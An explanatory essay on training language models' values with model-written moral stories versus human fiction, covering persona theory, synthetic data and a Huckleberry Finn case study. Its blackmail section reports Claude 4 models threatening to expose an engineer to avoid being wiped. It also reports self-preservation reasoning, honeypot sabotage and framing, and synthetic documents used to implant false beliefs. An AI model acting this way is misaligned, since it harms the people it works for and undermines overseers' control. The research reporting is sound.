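# Model-Written Moral Stories and Human Literary Fiction as Training Data for AI Values

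## What does it mean to train a model's values on stories?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It learns almost everything it can do from text chosen by its developers and written by people or other programs. The developers use most of this text to teach the model facts and skills, and a smaller share, called value training data, to change how it behaves or what it prefers.

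Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has used thousands of short stories to teach models values. Language models wrote the stories, and in each one an AI character behaves admirably. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this training and reports that models misbehaved less in tests afterwards. Critics suspect that such stories reduce goodness to lessons and stock scenes, and that a model would learn more from novels and short stories by human writers. To judge whether they are right, we need to know something about how a model learns from a story.

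### Learning by prediction

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a training text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that does come next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | all the text before it)

The loss is almost zero for a confident right guess and large for a confident wrong one. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

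In an invented story, a bakery's till is forty euros short because Tomas miscounted it, but the owner blames Ines, who started on Monday. When the owner asks who closed up on Friday, Tomas can confess with an answer that begins with "I" or lie with one that begins with "Ines". Suppose a half-trained model gives "I" a probability of 30% and "Ines" 40%, but gives them 55% and 20% when the story has this sentence near the start: "Tomas still had the apron from his own first week, with the burn on the pocket." If the next word is "I", the model's loss (the negative natural log of the probability it gave that word) is 1.20 without the apron sentence and 0.60 with it. Because using the apron improves the prediction, training strengthens whatever links that kind of detail to that kind of act, even though the story never states that people who remember their own first week are fairer to beginners.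 Whether real models pick up links this fine is disputed.

They certainly pick up coarser ones. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the opening of a story to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was trained only to predict text. In the story, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the finished passage, David protects his own ambitions and writes her a lukewarm reference. The paper argues that a model has to represent what Linda and David each believe and want, and something about the author, to continue such a story plausibly.

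Training a model to predict stories is not by itself a reason to expect it to behave better. A model can learn to predict a liar's next words without lying to anyone. Stories can affect how a chatbot treats its users only if something connects the characters in them with the character the chatbot plays, and that connection depends on the later stages of training.

### The stages of training, and where stories enter

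Most developers don't publish their training recipes, but the Allen Institute for AI does, so its Olmo 3 models make a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage. The first stage, pretraining, trains the model on prediction, as described above, over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. Midtraining continues with the same kind of prediction on a smaller, selected mix, here 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and general knowledge. The model then trains on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue any document but has no settled role.

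Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Olmo team first trains it on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers.

The boundaries between training stages are not clearly defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training.

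Stories can enter a model's training at several points. Pretraining data already includes novels, and *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) examines what BERT, an early language model, learned from the fiction in its training data. Developers can also add stories to the pretraining mix. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added model-written documents about AI systems, some of them science fiction, which made up about 1% of the text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training brought most of the benefit. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by contrast, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that late additions were less effective. They inserted short first-person moral reflections, which are not stories, into about 10% of pretraining documents, and the reflections improved the model's values less when they appeared only at the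 end. The two teams used different texts and tests, so each finding may hold for the case it studied.

A later entry point is synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on model-written documents that resemble ordinary text such as articles and stories, in place of chat transcripts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts, for instance that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. Their procedure runs as follows:

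1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
2. Have a model list types of document that might exist in that world, then ideas for each type, then full drafts, and then have it criticise and revise the drafts.
3. Mix the results with an equal number of ordinary web pages (40,000 of each), so that the trained model does not bring up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations.
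4. Train on the mixture by next-token prediction.

The same procedure yields training data for values if the documents portray how a good AI behaves instead of asserting a false fact, and if they can include short stories. It can be used at different stages of training. Slocum and colleagues applied it to a finished assistant, whereas Kutasov and colleagues applied it to a base model and trained on chat transcripts afterwards. Their roughly 12,000 stories about psychologically healthy AI characters totaled about 30 million tokens, which would be one part in 200,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining text.

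### The assistant as a character

A base model can already act as a crude assistant. If a document is laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the model will continue it with what such an assistant would plausibly write. Post-training refines this character, which is called the assistant persona. Minder and colleagues define a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has a single persona in this sense.

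Marks and colleagues' persona selection model explains an AI assistant's behavior mainly by the character it plays. They do not present the idea as new. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They therefore predict that training on a prompt and response makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that response to that prompt.

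The rule accounts for some odd results. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when users hadn't asked for them, and the models went on to express wishes to harm people. A person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training counted as evidence of malice. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controls such changes also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. In another experiment, a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

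The Pangolin result is the most relevant to stories because the model learned about the character by reading about it. If descriptions can shape the Assistant, so can fiction, and much of the fiction about AI features characters like HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make paperclips. Nothing in their training would reward this, but it is a stock example in writing about AI catastrophe. They therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. Stories about humans may also shape the Assistant, since *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that an assistant takes on traits of the human characters it most resembles.

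Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. One extreme possibility is that the underlying network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. The other is that the network runs the character as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. One of their experiments doesn't fit either view well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a city's water, and the model had to predict the user's next word. It put 88% on the side that led to the puzzle and 1% on the other, while in a set of similar tests its base model split about evenly. The Assistant's preferences had affected the model's prediction of what the user would say. If networks turn out to have goals outside the persona, better stories might improve the character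 but leave those goals unchanged.

### Four kinds of text

People discussing "human" and "AI" stories tend to confuse who wrote a text with whether its purpose is to teach. Four kinds of text need separate names.

Human literary fiction means novels and short stories that people wrote as literature, such as *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Human didactic tales, by contrast, state a lesson or arrange events to prove one. In the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree, the boy admits to chopping down the tree and his father praises him. *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, a study of children, summarizes the tale's logic as a promise that honest people will be rewarded. "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" also teaches honesty, but does so by showing a liar being punished.

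Model-written moral fiction is fiction that a language model writes to depict good conduct, usually to train another model. *Special Persona Training* describes a large example from a project called Hyperstition AI, which produced forty thousand stories of about ten thousand words each. The stories are about benevolent beings with the placeholder name "XXF", in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

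The same project also had a model retell human plots. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron presents five thousand novel-length works built on existing plots, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion. He borrowed the plots because models were bad at planning their own. They lost track of what a story had set up and still had to resolve, and the results grew similar. The books follow a version of the human author's events in the model's own words, which makes them useful for testing whether a novel's moral value lies in its plot or its prose.

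*Huckleberry Finn* and an XXF story differ in both author and purpose. If a model learned more from the novel, the reason might be that a person wrote it, or simply that it isn't preachy.

### Three meanings of "better"

One kind of story might be better art than another. It might be a better record of moral knowledge, with more about how people deceive themselves or what they give up to stay loyal. Or it might do more to make the people who read it, or the models trained on it, behave better. Philosophers treat these merits separately. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* discusses aesthetic, moral and cognitive value under separate headings, and the same encyclopedia's *Ethical Criticism of Art* distinguishes the debate over what belongs to aesthetic value from the causal thesis that some literature has good moral effects on its audience.

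The three don't always go together in practice. Readers called the XXF stories "surprisingly readable", but *Special Persona Training* tentatively reports that they seemed less effective than dense, repetitive text insisting that the angelic beings are always good and that the model is one of them. Its author suspects that the stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not nearly repetitive enough for training. A great novel might also contain much truth about guilt without changing a model's conduct.

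The claim that stories shape values is shaky even for human readers. Parents have long told children moral tales to make them honest. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* tests this practice and describes the existing evidence as "limited and controversial".

### The case for human fiction

The critics' suspicion is easier to examine as an argument with four premises. Below, "texture" means the moral content that a story conveys without stating: mixed motives, the sacrifices involved in acting well, implied judgements, revealing details and unresolved conflicts.

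1. Literary fiction has moral texture, and this texture amounts to moral knowledge.
2. Training on a text passes its texture to the model, along with what the text states.
3. Model-written moral fiction lacks this texture.
4. A model trained on fiction without it behaves worse than one trained on fiction that has it.

The argument depends on all four premises. If training passes on only what a text states, then a story that spells out its lesson is better training material than a subtle novel. If the right prompt can get models to write with texture, novels are unnecessary. Someone who thought each premise was 80% likely, and independent of the others, would put the chance that all four are true at only about 41%.

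Developers should care most about premise 4, but evidence for the other three premises does not establish it. A model might have a poor grasp of mixed motives and still decline to blackmail anyone. Many tests of AI conduct are honeypot evaluations, which offer a model a tempting chance to do something plainly wrong. The weakness could show up elsewhere, such as in the model's advice to someone torn between a sick parent and a job abroad. It is also disputed whether documents of this kind change conduct in realistic use at all. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found little difference in realistic use between training on aligned documents and training on misaligned ones.

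### The case for writing the data

Developers who have a model write stories can decide what the stories contain. Kutasov and colleagues used a pipeline to generate documents about Claude's constitution, including fiction. The pipeline starts with about a hundred document types, divides them into several thousand subtypes, and drafts documents for each. A fresh copy of the model then rewrites every draft. The instructions forbid any scene in which a real AI model acts against the constitution, and they ban common names such as Chen and Sarah to limit repetition. Narration can describe a character's reasons and state of mind as well as their actions more easily than a chat transcript can.

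Spelling out reasons is useful because examples of good behaviour rarely show which value lies behind them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, which expressed a taste for certain cheeses. One copy had first read documents that attributed the taste to a preference for affordable things, and the other had read documents that attributed it to a preference for American things. The first copy then favoured cheaper art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political views. The documents were expository rather than stories, but the results suggest that the explicit explanation critics find heavy-handed may help determine which values a model learns.

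Stories written for training can also supply characters that literature lacks. *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction*, a page last edited in January 2024, argued that a well-behaved AI would be far more selfless than real people are, and that no such AI yet existed to write about. Marks and colleagues describe traits that few heroes of novels have. They say an assistant should be comfortable with being switched off, able to coordinate with many copies of itself, and untroubled by having no lasting memory.

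Models can also generate thousands of documents about the same dilemma, sorted by how it ends, and no library holds a comparable collection of human-written stories. Tice and colleagues generated 14,944,632 documents, about 11 billion tokens, based on 2,671 test questions. Each question had on average about 2,800 documents in which an AI chose well and about as many in which it chose badly, so the team could train otherwise identical models on opposite examples and compare them.

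## What moral knowledge is literary fiction said to carry without stating it?

The critics' first premise is that literary fiction has moral texture and that this texture amounts to moral knowledge. People clearly know some things they can't put into words, but it is less clear that a novel can contain such knowledge, or that a good summary would lose it. One chapter of *Huckleberry Finn*, which philosophers have argued over for fifty years, is a good test case.

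### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. He called this tacit knowledge. For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say which features we go by. In his account, we rely on the features while attending to the face.

Cycling is another common example of tacit knowledge. Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* describes the mechanics. To turn without skidding, a rider has to lean into the turn, and gets the bicycle to lean by briefly steering the opposite way. Children learn to do this, and most never find out that they do. Experienced cyclists who get on a tricycle often steer it in the wrong direction, because the habit persists on a machine that can't lean. Tacit knowledge can be made explicit, and engineers have since measured and explained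 the manoeuvre, but reading their explanation won't teach anyone to ride.

A book can hold traces of its writer's tacit knowledge, though it has none of its own in Polanyi's sense because it can't ride a bicycle or recognise a face. A film of a good cyclist records how the rider steers briefly left before turning right, even if nobody in the film mentions it and the rider may not know about it. Someone who studied enough such films could work out the technique. By analogy, a text holds tacit moral knowledge if the writer's understanding of people guided the choice of details, and a competent reader can use those details to reach a true judgement that no sentence in the text expresses. To test whether a detail matters, one can change it and see whether the judgement changes too. This definition depends on the reader, so some people may learn nothing from a page that teaches others something.

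### The paraphrase argument

Iris Murdoch, Martha Nussbaum and Cora Diamond all gave reasons to think that summaries lose the moral knowledge that novels carry without stating it. If they are right, developers can't replace novels with summaries in training data without losing that knowledge.

Murdoch, Nussbaum and Diamond all claim that some moral content lies in how a story is told and is lost in paraphrase. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Murdoch imagines a woman who finds her daughter-in-law common and noisy but always treats her impeccably. Over time the woman looks again and comes to see the girl as spontaneous and youthful, though her own behaviour doesn't change. Murdoch counts this as moral progress, but a report of what the woman did would miss it, because the change is in which descriptions she finds apt. Nussbaum, in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), argues that a novelist's style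 expresses a view of what matters, so a plain restatement may express a different one. Diamond's essay "Anything but Argument?" (1982) holds that writers such as Dickens change what readers care about by engaging their imagination, without offering an argument.

Readers' disagreements about the moral of a story give this some indirect support. One reader of Aesop's fable about the ant that won't share its food with the grasshopper may learn that hard work pays off, and another that people with plenty should share. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected 588 morals for 14 novels from readers in 14 languages. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, morals written in different languages averaged 0.42. Morals written in the same language averaged only about 0.01 higher, so most of the variation was between individuals. However, the participants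 had read plot summaries of a few hundred words, so the result shows how much a plot leaves open to interpretation but can't show what the way a novel is told adds.

In the same study, language models wrote morals. Human judges preferred the morals from the best models, but these clustered around a narrower set of widely shared values. If a developer had a model extract the lesson from each novel and then trained on those lessons, they would probably be the familiar ones.

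### Huck, Jim and the slave hunters

Huck, a white boy who has run away from his violent father, narrates all of Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. He is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. In chapter 16 they expect to reach Cairo, in the free state of Illinois, at any moment. Neither can keep still, Jim because he is excited and Huck because it has dawned on him that he is helping to take the property of Miss Watson, who had tried to teach him his lessons and his manners.

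Jim then says he will save up to buy his wife out of slavery, and the two of them will work to buy their children. If the owner won't sell, they will get an abolitionist to steal the children. Huck is horrified and decides to paddle ashore and report Jim. He at once feels happy and light. Jim, who thinks Huck is going to look for Cairo, lays his old coat in the bottom of the canoe for him to sit on and calls him the only friend he has.

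Before Huck reaches the shore, two armed men looking for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell them and can't. He says the man is white, says it is his sick father, and begs them to help tow the raft in. They guess the illness is smallpox, float him two twenty-dollar gold pieces on a board, and leave. Huck goes back to Jim sure he has done wrong.

Almost every moral judgement in the chapter is one that a modern reader rejects:

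| What the speaker says | What a reader concludes | What supports the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Huck says it lowers Jim to talk of stealing his children. | Jim loves his children, and the law that makes them someone else's property is wrong. | Huck calls them Jim's children and another man's belongings in the same breath. |
| Huck thinks his conscience tells him what is right. | His conscience repeats what a slave-owning town taught him. | Its complaints concern wrongs to white owners and never wrongs to Jim. |
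| Huck says he hadn't "the spunk of a rabbit". | He is brave and quick-witted. | He lies to two men with guns, and scares them away from the raft by begging them to help tow it ashore. |
| The men say they are doing the boy a kindness. | They do pity him, but help only from a distance and at other people's risk. | They advise him to tell the next town that his family has chills and fever. |

To get from the first column to the second, a reader has to notice that Huck's verdict on himself doesn't fit what he does. The reader also has to bring the belief that slavery is wrong, because the chapter doesn't supply it. Such a reader can trust Huck's account of what happened and how it felt, but not his judgment of it. A reader who approved of slavery could follow every event and agree with Huck that he was weak.

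Huck faces the crisis again in chapter 31, after a swindler sells Jim back into captivity. He writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, and feels washed clean of sin. Then he remembers how, on their journey, Jim stood Huck's watch as well as his own to let him sleep, and how glad Jim was when Huck came back out of the fog. He can't remember anything that would harden him against Jim. He decides that he will go to hell, and tears up the letter. Huck never makes an argument against slavery, and none of his memories is one.

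### What moves Huck

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) points out that all the reasons in the raft chapter are on one side. Huck's arguments for betraying Jim are that Jim's owner did Huck no harm and that Huck knew what he was doing. Against these he has only the sick feeling that Jim's thanks give him. Bennett therefore describes a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, by which he means any fellow feeling, not a judgement about what one ought to do. He concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies but not always give way to them. For example, a mother should still hand her terrified child over to the doctor when the child clings to her.

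Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, objects that Bennett turns Huck into a soft-hearted boy who does good by accident. In her view, a person deserves praise for a right act only if they were moved by the features that make it right. A grocer who charges fair prices purely to protect his profits therefore deserves no praise for doing so. She thinks Huck does deserve praise, because he has come to see, by spending time with Jim, that Jim is a person like himself, with much the same language, ignorance and superstitions. He has already surprised himself by apologising to Jim. Huck acts on this perception without believing, even unconsciously, that he is doing right. If Arpaly is right, Huck has tacit moral knowledge, much like a cyclist's knowledge of how to steer.

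Holton thinks both of them misread Huck. Cyclists don't notice their opposite turns, whereas Huck notices his change of plan and agonises over it. When Twain read the episode on stage in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. So Holton's Huck is confused, and his feeling for Jim already looks moral to him. His conscience is unreliable, and would have tormented him whichever way he chose.

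Bennett, Arpaly and Holton agree that Huck was right to lie, but each draws a different lesson from the chapter and can cite lines to support it. This supports the paraphrase argument, but it also makes the word "knowledge" harder to defend, since they can't all be right about Huck's mind. The chapter shows that Huck acts well and that his conscience misleads him, but leaves open why he acts well. Real people's motives are often just as hard to determine.

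A vivid scene may also be false. Holton cites the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who avoided fictional examples in his study of evil because popular ideas of evildoers differ so much from real evildoers. Twain's scene is more trustworthy, because he grew up in slave-owning Missouri and shared its beliefs. When he was ten, he saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him. Twain believed the man had the right to do it but felt that it was somehow wrong, though he couldn't have explained why.

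### The parts of moral texture

The chapter suggests five properties that a person, or a program, could look for in any story:

| Property | What to look for | In Huck's story |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed motives | Feelings or reasons that pull a character in different directions and are still doing so when the character acts | Huck wants to be good, feels he has wronged Miss Watson, and can't bear to hurt Jim. |
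| The price of acting well | A right act that costs the character something they care about | Huck gives up his good opinion of himself and, in chapter 31, his hope of heaven. |
| Implied judgement | A gap between a speaker's verdict and the one that events support | Huck calls his courage weakness. |
| Telling detail | A small fact that changes how a reader sees someone, though the plot could do without it | Jim lays his coat in the canoe. |
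| Conflict left open | A moral question that neither the characters nor the plot answer | Huck asks why he should learn to do right if it feels no better than doing wrong, and gives up. |

The story of George Washington and the cherry tree has almost none of these. The boy loses nothing in the end by being honest, and his father states the moral judgment aloud. A retelling can also lose them while keeping the plot. For example, the model-written *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion could include the smallpox lie but leave out the coat.

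### What a next-word predictor could learn

Training a model to predict text rewards it for using anything that makes later words easier to guess, as telling details and mixed motives often do. Jim's coat and his thanks make it more likely that Huck will fail to betray him, and Huck's hesitation makes it more likely still. The later text also reflects how painful acting well can be, because Huck goes on to describe how low he feels.

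An implied judgement is harder to learn from the novel alone. Huck never takes back his verdict on himself, so a model could predict much of his narration by modelling a boy who believes it. Models are also trained on criticism, study guides and probably Bennett, which all explain the irony, so a model that explains it well may have learned the explanation from them.

The meaning of a detail in a novel is also harder to grasp when it depends on another detail far away in the book. *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) argues that later details in fiction constantly change the significance of earlier ones. In *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, the slave hunters pay forty dollars to stay away from the raft. Fifteen chapters later the swindler sells Jim for forty dollars, and Huck, who is disgusted at the price, doesn't mention that the sums match. Elkins cites a reading comprehension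 test on whole novels, in which models judged 59.8% of claims correctly when the evidence was in a single sentence and 41.6% when they had to combine evidence from across the book. Those models are now old, so the gap is better evidence of what makes novels hard than of what current models can do.

Some of the content depends on what readers have lived through. Bennett gives the example of the poet Wilfred Owen, an enthusiastic soldier who became a near-pacifist because his experience of the First World War produced feelings that forced him to revise a principle. Anyone who has come close to letting down a friend knows what Huck means when he says he felt sick. A model can learn from that sentence and millions like it when people say such things and what they tend to do next, but it may never learn what the feeling is like. It is an open question whether it needs to in order to behave well.

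Developers want models to have moral knowledge that nobody has fully written down. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to take moral intuitions seriously as data even when they are hard to justify systematically. It doesn't define words like "goodness" and uses them to mean whatever they ordinarily mean in context. Claude has to learn those meanings from how people use the words, but it might learn them just as well from letters, court judgments and arguments on internet forums as from novels.

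### Objections to the premise

Anyone who can identify what a story implies can presumably write it down. Holton reports that Twain did this when he introduced the episode on tour, describing a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience" in which conscience loses. But the statement wouldn't have helped Huck much, because he would still have had to work out which of his promptings came from the sound heart, and the bad ones felt to him like duty. Recognising a case of a rule is a separate ability from knowing the rule, and stories give practice in it.

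This reply is limited, because a writer could add advice on telling the two apart, with fifty worked cases, and the resulting document might teach as much as the novel. Explicit reasons do help in training. Kutasov and colleagues got better results from examples in which an assistant explained its good conduct than from examples of the conduct alone. The paraphrase argument shows that a short summary loses something, but not that only literature can supply it.

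Another worry is that fiction can convey prejudice without stating it, just as it can convey insight. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) argues this from the last part of *Huckleberry Finn*, which philosophers tend to skip. Jim is a prisoner in a cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Tom knows that Miss Watson has already freed Jim in her will, but he wants an escape like the ones in adventure novels, so the boys spend three weeks filling the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked.

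Clarke finds the same blindness in the raft chapter, where Huck sympathizes with the stranger who owns Jim's children but not with the children. Near the end of the book, Huck explains Jim's goodness by deciding that Jim is white inside, which makes Jim an exception and leaves Huck's view of other Black people unchanged. Clarke also argues that the raft chapter fits two accounts of Huck equally well. Huck may have sensed that Jim is a person, as Arpaly believes, or only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than other slaves.

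Many literary scholars read the last chapters as an allegory of how the United States treated Black people after the Civil War, and on that reading Twain is condemning the cruelty. Readers need convictions from outside the book to see it that way, as they do to recognize the irony on the raft. A model without those convictions could learn from these pages that a good Black man is an exception. Texture can therefore convey falsehoods as well as truths, and the falsehoods are harder to catch than in a didactic story, where an editor can find and delete the sentence that states the bad lesson.

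The American judge Richard Posner went further in "Against Ethical Criticism" (1997). He argued that moral content has little to do with literary merit, since readers rightly admire works whose values they reject, and that immersion in literature doesn't make people better. Nussbaum, one of his targets, replied that she had made her claims only for particular novels, not for literature as a whole. Premise 1 can still hold with that limit, because it requires only that some novels contain moral knowledge. Posner's doubt that literature improves people bears more on premise 4. But if he is right about merit, a developer can't choose training data by literary reputation and would have to judge the moral content of each book.

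## Do models behave better after training on model-written stories about good AIs?

Kutasov and colleagues found that Anthropic's models behaved better after training on model-written stories about good AIs. Tice and colleagues, led from Geodesic Research in Cambridge, trained smaller models on up to 29 times as much fiction and found that it helped far less than short, direct documents. Neither team tested human fiction, so their results don't settle the critics' fourth premise, that a model behaves worse if its stories lack moral texture. But the two sets of stories were very different, and working out why one succeeded gives some idea of how well novels would work as training data.

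### Why Claude turned to blackmail

Anthropic's stories were meant to stop models from resorting to blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did this in a fictional test. In the test, the model handles a company's email, which reveals that the company is about to wipe the model and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Claude 4 models were among those that threatened to expose him. In one transcript, the model calls blackmail an ethical grey area, then argues that it can't serve its assigned goal if it no longer exists.

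Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, some unrelated part of training might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools such as an email account. In an unfamiliar situation, they suggest, the model treats its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and acts like an AI character in that story. It probably learned how such characters act from science fiction, where AIs often behave badly.

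The evidence includes a test that gives the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This fits the idea that safety training improved a character called Claude without changing how the model expects other AIs to behave. It doesn't show that those expectations came from science fiction, though, since a model could also learn about blackmail from thrillers or court reports.

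Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text without documents that discussed AI or portrayed sinister machines such as HAL 9000. The unfiltered model chose the worse of two actions on their test 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the filtered model. So training text about AI does affect how a model predicts an AI will act. But the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including factual ones, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to fiction.

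### How Anthropic made its stories

For its first experiment, Anthropic had a base model write the stories. The prompt consisted of the constitution, a statement that Anthropic had asked Claude for stories about superintelligent AI in the spirit of that document, and a title, from which the base model continued. The stories were obviously fictional, and the prompt didn't steer them towards blackmail or the other situations in the tests.

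The team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on a general set of chats. They compared it with a model trained only on the chats. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often in honeypot evaluations.

In the later set of about 12,000 stories, Kutasov and colleagues wanted the AI to show good "mental health", because they reasoned that a model's knowledge of characters comes largely from human psychology. The AI sets boundaries, keeps its self-criticism in check and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes its feelings or gives its inner monologue. For example, a user might berate an AI for a mistake, and the narrator would follow its thoughts as it admits the mistake without grovelling. Many of the stories depict only a hard conversation with a user. The researchers hoped that the assistant would take after a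 psychologically healthy person, including in situations that no story covers.

Anthropic added these stories to a larger collection of documents about Claude's constitution. Adding them reduced rates of blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with training on the other documents alone. For example, a reduction of that size would bring a 30% rate down to between 10% and 23%.

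Training on the constitution documents also reduced blackmail. A collection of more than 300 million tokens, some of it fiction, cut the rate from over 60% to 25%, and a large collection that emphasised positive stories cut it from 65% to 19%. The remaining 19% was measured before the reinforcement learning that a commercial model would also receive.

Part of the improvement might have come from adding more text, because blackmail kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. But the 12,000 stories came to only about 30 million tokens, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain a threefold drop, though it might explain some of the smaller drops.

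A more serious problem is that no model in these comparisons was trained on other fiction instead of the stories about good AIs. Stories about kind nurses might have worked just as well. Kutasov and colleagues are uncertain what makes the stories work. They believe the focus on psychological health matters, but say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough.

### Do stated reasons help?

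Anthropic's experiments with chat transcripts suggest that explaining good behavior is useful in training, at least when the character who acts well gives the reasons, although critics object to stories that explain their own morals.

The team generated scenarios that closely resembled the honeypot tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. Training on them reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little, from 22% to 15% on average across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

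They then wrote a new set of responses to the same kind of scenario. This time they gave the assistant extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant resisted as before, but explained its reasons more fully. In a transcript made without the instructions, an AI that inspects damaged boats analyses boat safety at length, then takes only a couple of sentences to decline to sabotage a rival system. In one made with them, an AI that could falsify performance data lists its obligations, says that the method of comparing systems is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. Training on the fuller transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

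The instructions also changed the assistant's attitudes by telling it to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Some of the drop from 15% to 3% may therefore come from what the assistant valued rather than how fully it explained its reasons.

The most efficient training data was a set of "difficult advice" transcripts, which looked nothing like the tests. In these, the user has the ethical problem and the assistant gives advice. In one, a security architect at a power company wants to let automated defences cut off more of the grid without human approval. The assistant won't say how much more they should be allowed to cut off, and asks why an earlier automated response blacked out 47,000 customers. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts.

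How well the advice was written made a large difference. As the last step in producing each transcript, a copy of Claude reread the response alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Training on the rewritten responses reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step, which was hardly better than no training at all. The users' dilemmas were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the assistant handled them. A developer who judged training data by its topics and outcomes would miss this difference, and the same may be true of stories.

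Other teams' results also suggest that stating reasons helps. Li and colleagues' cheese experiment showed that an explanation can determine which value a model learns from an example. Minder and colleagues inserted moral reflections into pretraining documents. These averaged only 53 tokens, but they related each document to a constitution and cited its articles. Models trained on them from the start of pretraining made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that their training had never covered, and ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values.

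Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on fiction, which would compare stories that include a character's reasons with versions of the same stories that describe only the character's actions. The chat results suggest that the versions with reasons would work better. If so, a story like Huck's may offer readers a lot but would be poor training material for this purpose, because its hero can't give a single good reason for what he does.

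### Five thousand retold novels

The other large body of model-written moral fiction comes from Hyperstition AI, the project behind the retold *Huckleberry Finn*. Its name refers to the idea that a fiction can become true by being told, in this case that models trained on stories about good AIs will become good themselves.

Aaron got the plots for roughly the first 2,000 novels by asking Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT to summarise popular public-domain works beat by beat. The models often got confused, so he took the other 3,000 plots from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries. He also gave the model that wrote each book several pages of writing advice and three random tropes from TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling conventions. He judged that, with this much help, some models could write prose that was "nearly enjoyable to read".

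The project then wrote its stories about the benevolent beings called XXF. These were shorter and took the form of folk tales, journal entries or letters, with the XXF as an adviser, a village elder or a household member. The writers had trouble with principles such as avoiding racism, because the obvious villain for such a story is a racist, and they only sometimes found a way around this.

Geodesic wanted to find out whether a model could learn good character from stories about beings whose name had no prior associations, because people have associated "AI" with killer robots in fiction for decades. The researchers replaced "XXF" in the stories with a new token that appeared nowhere else in the training text, so that everything the model knew about these beings would come from the stories. After training, they could tell the model that it was one of them. Aaron wrote beforehand that he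 didn't really expect this to work but that it was cheap enough to try.

### Short documents beat long stories

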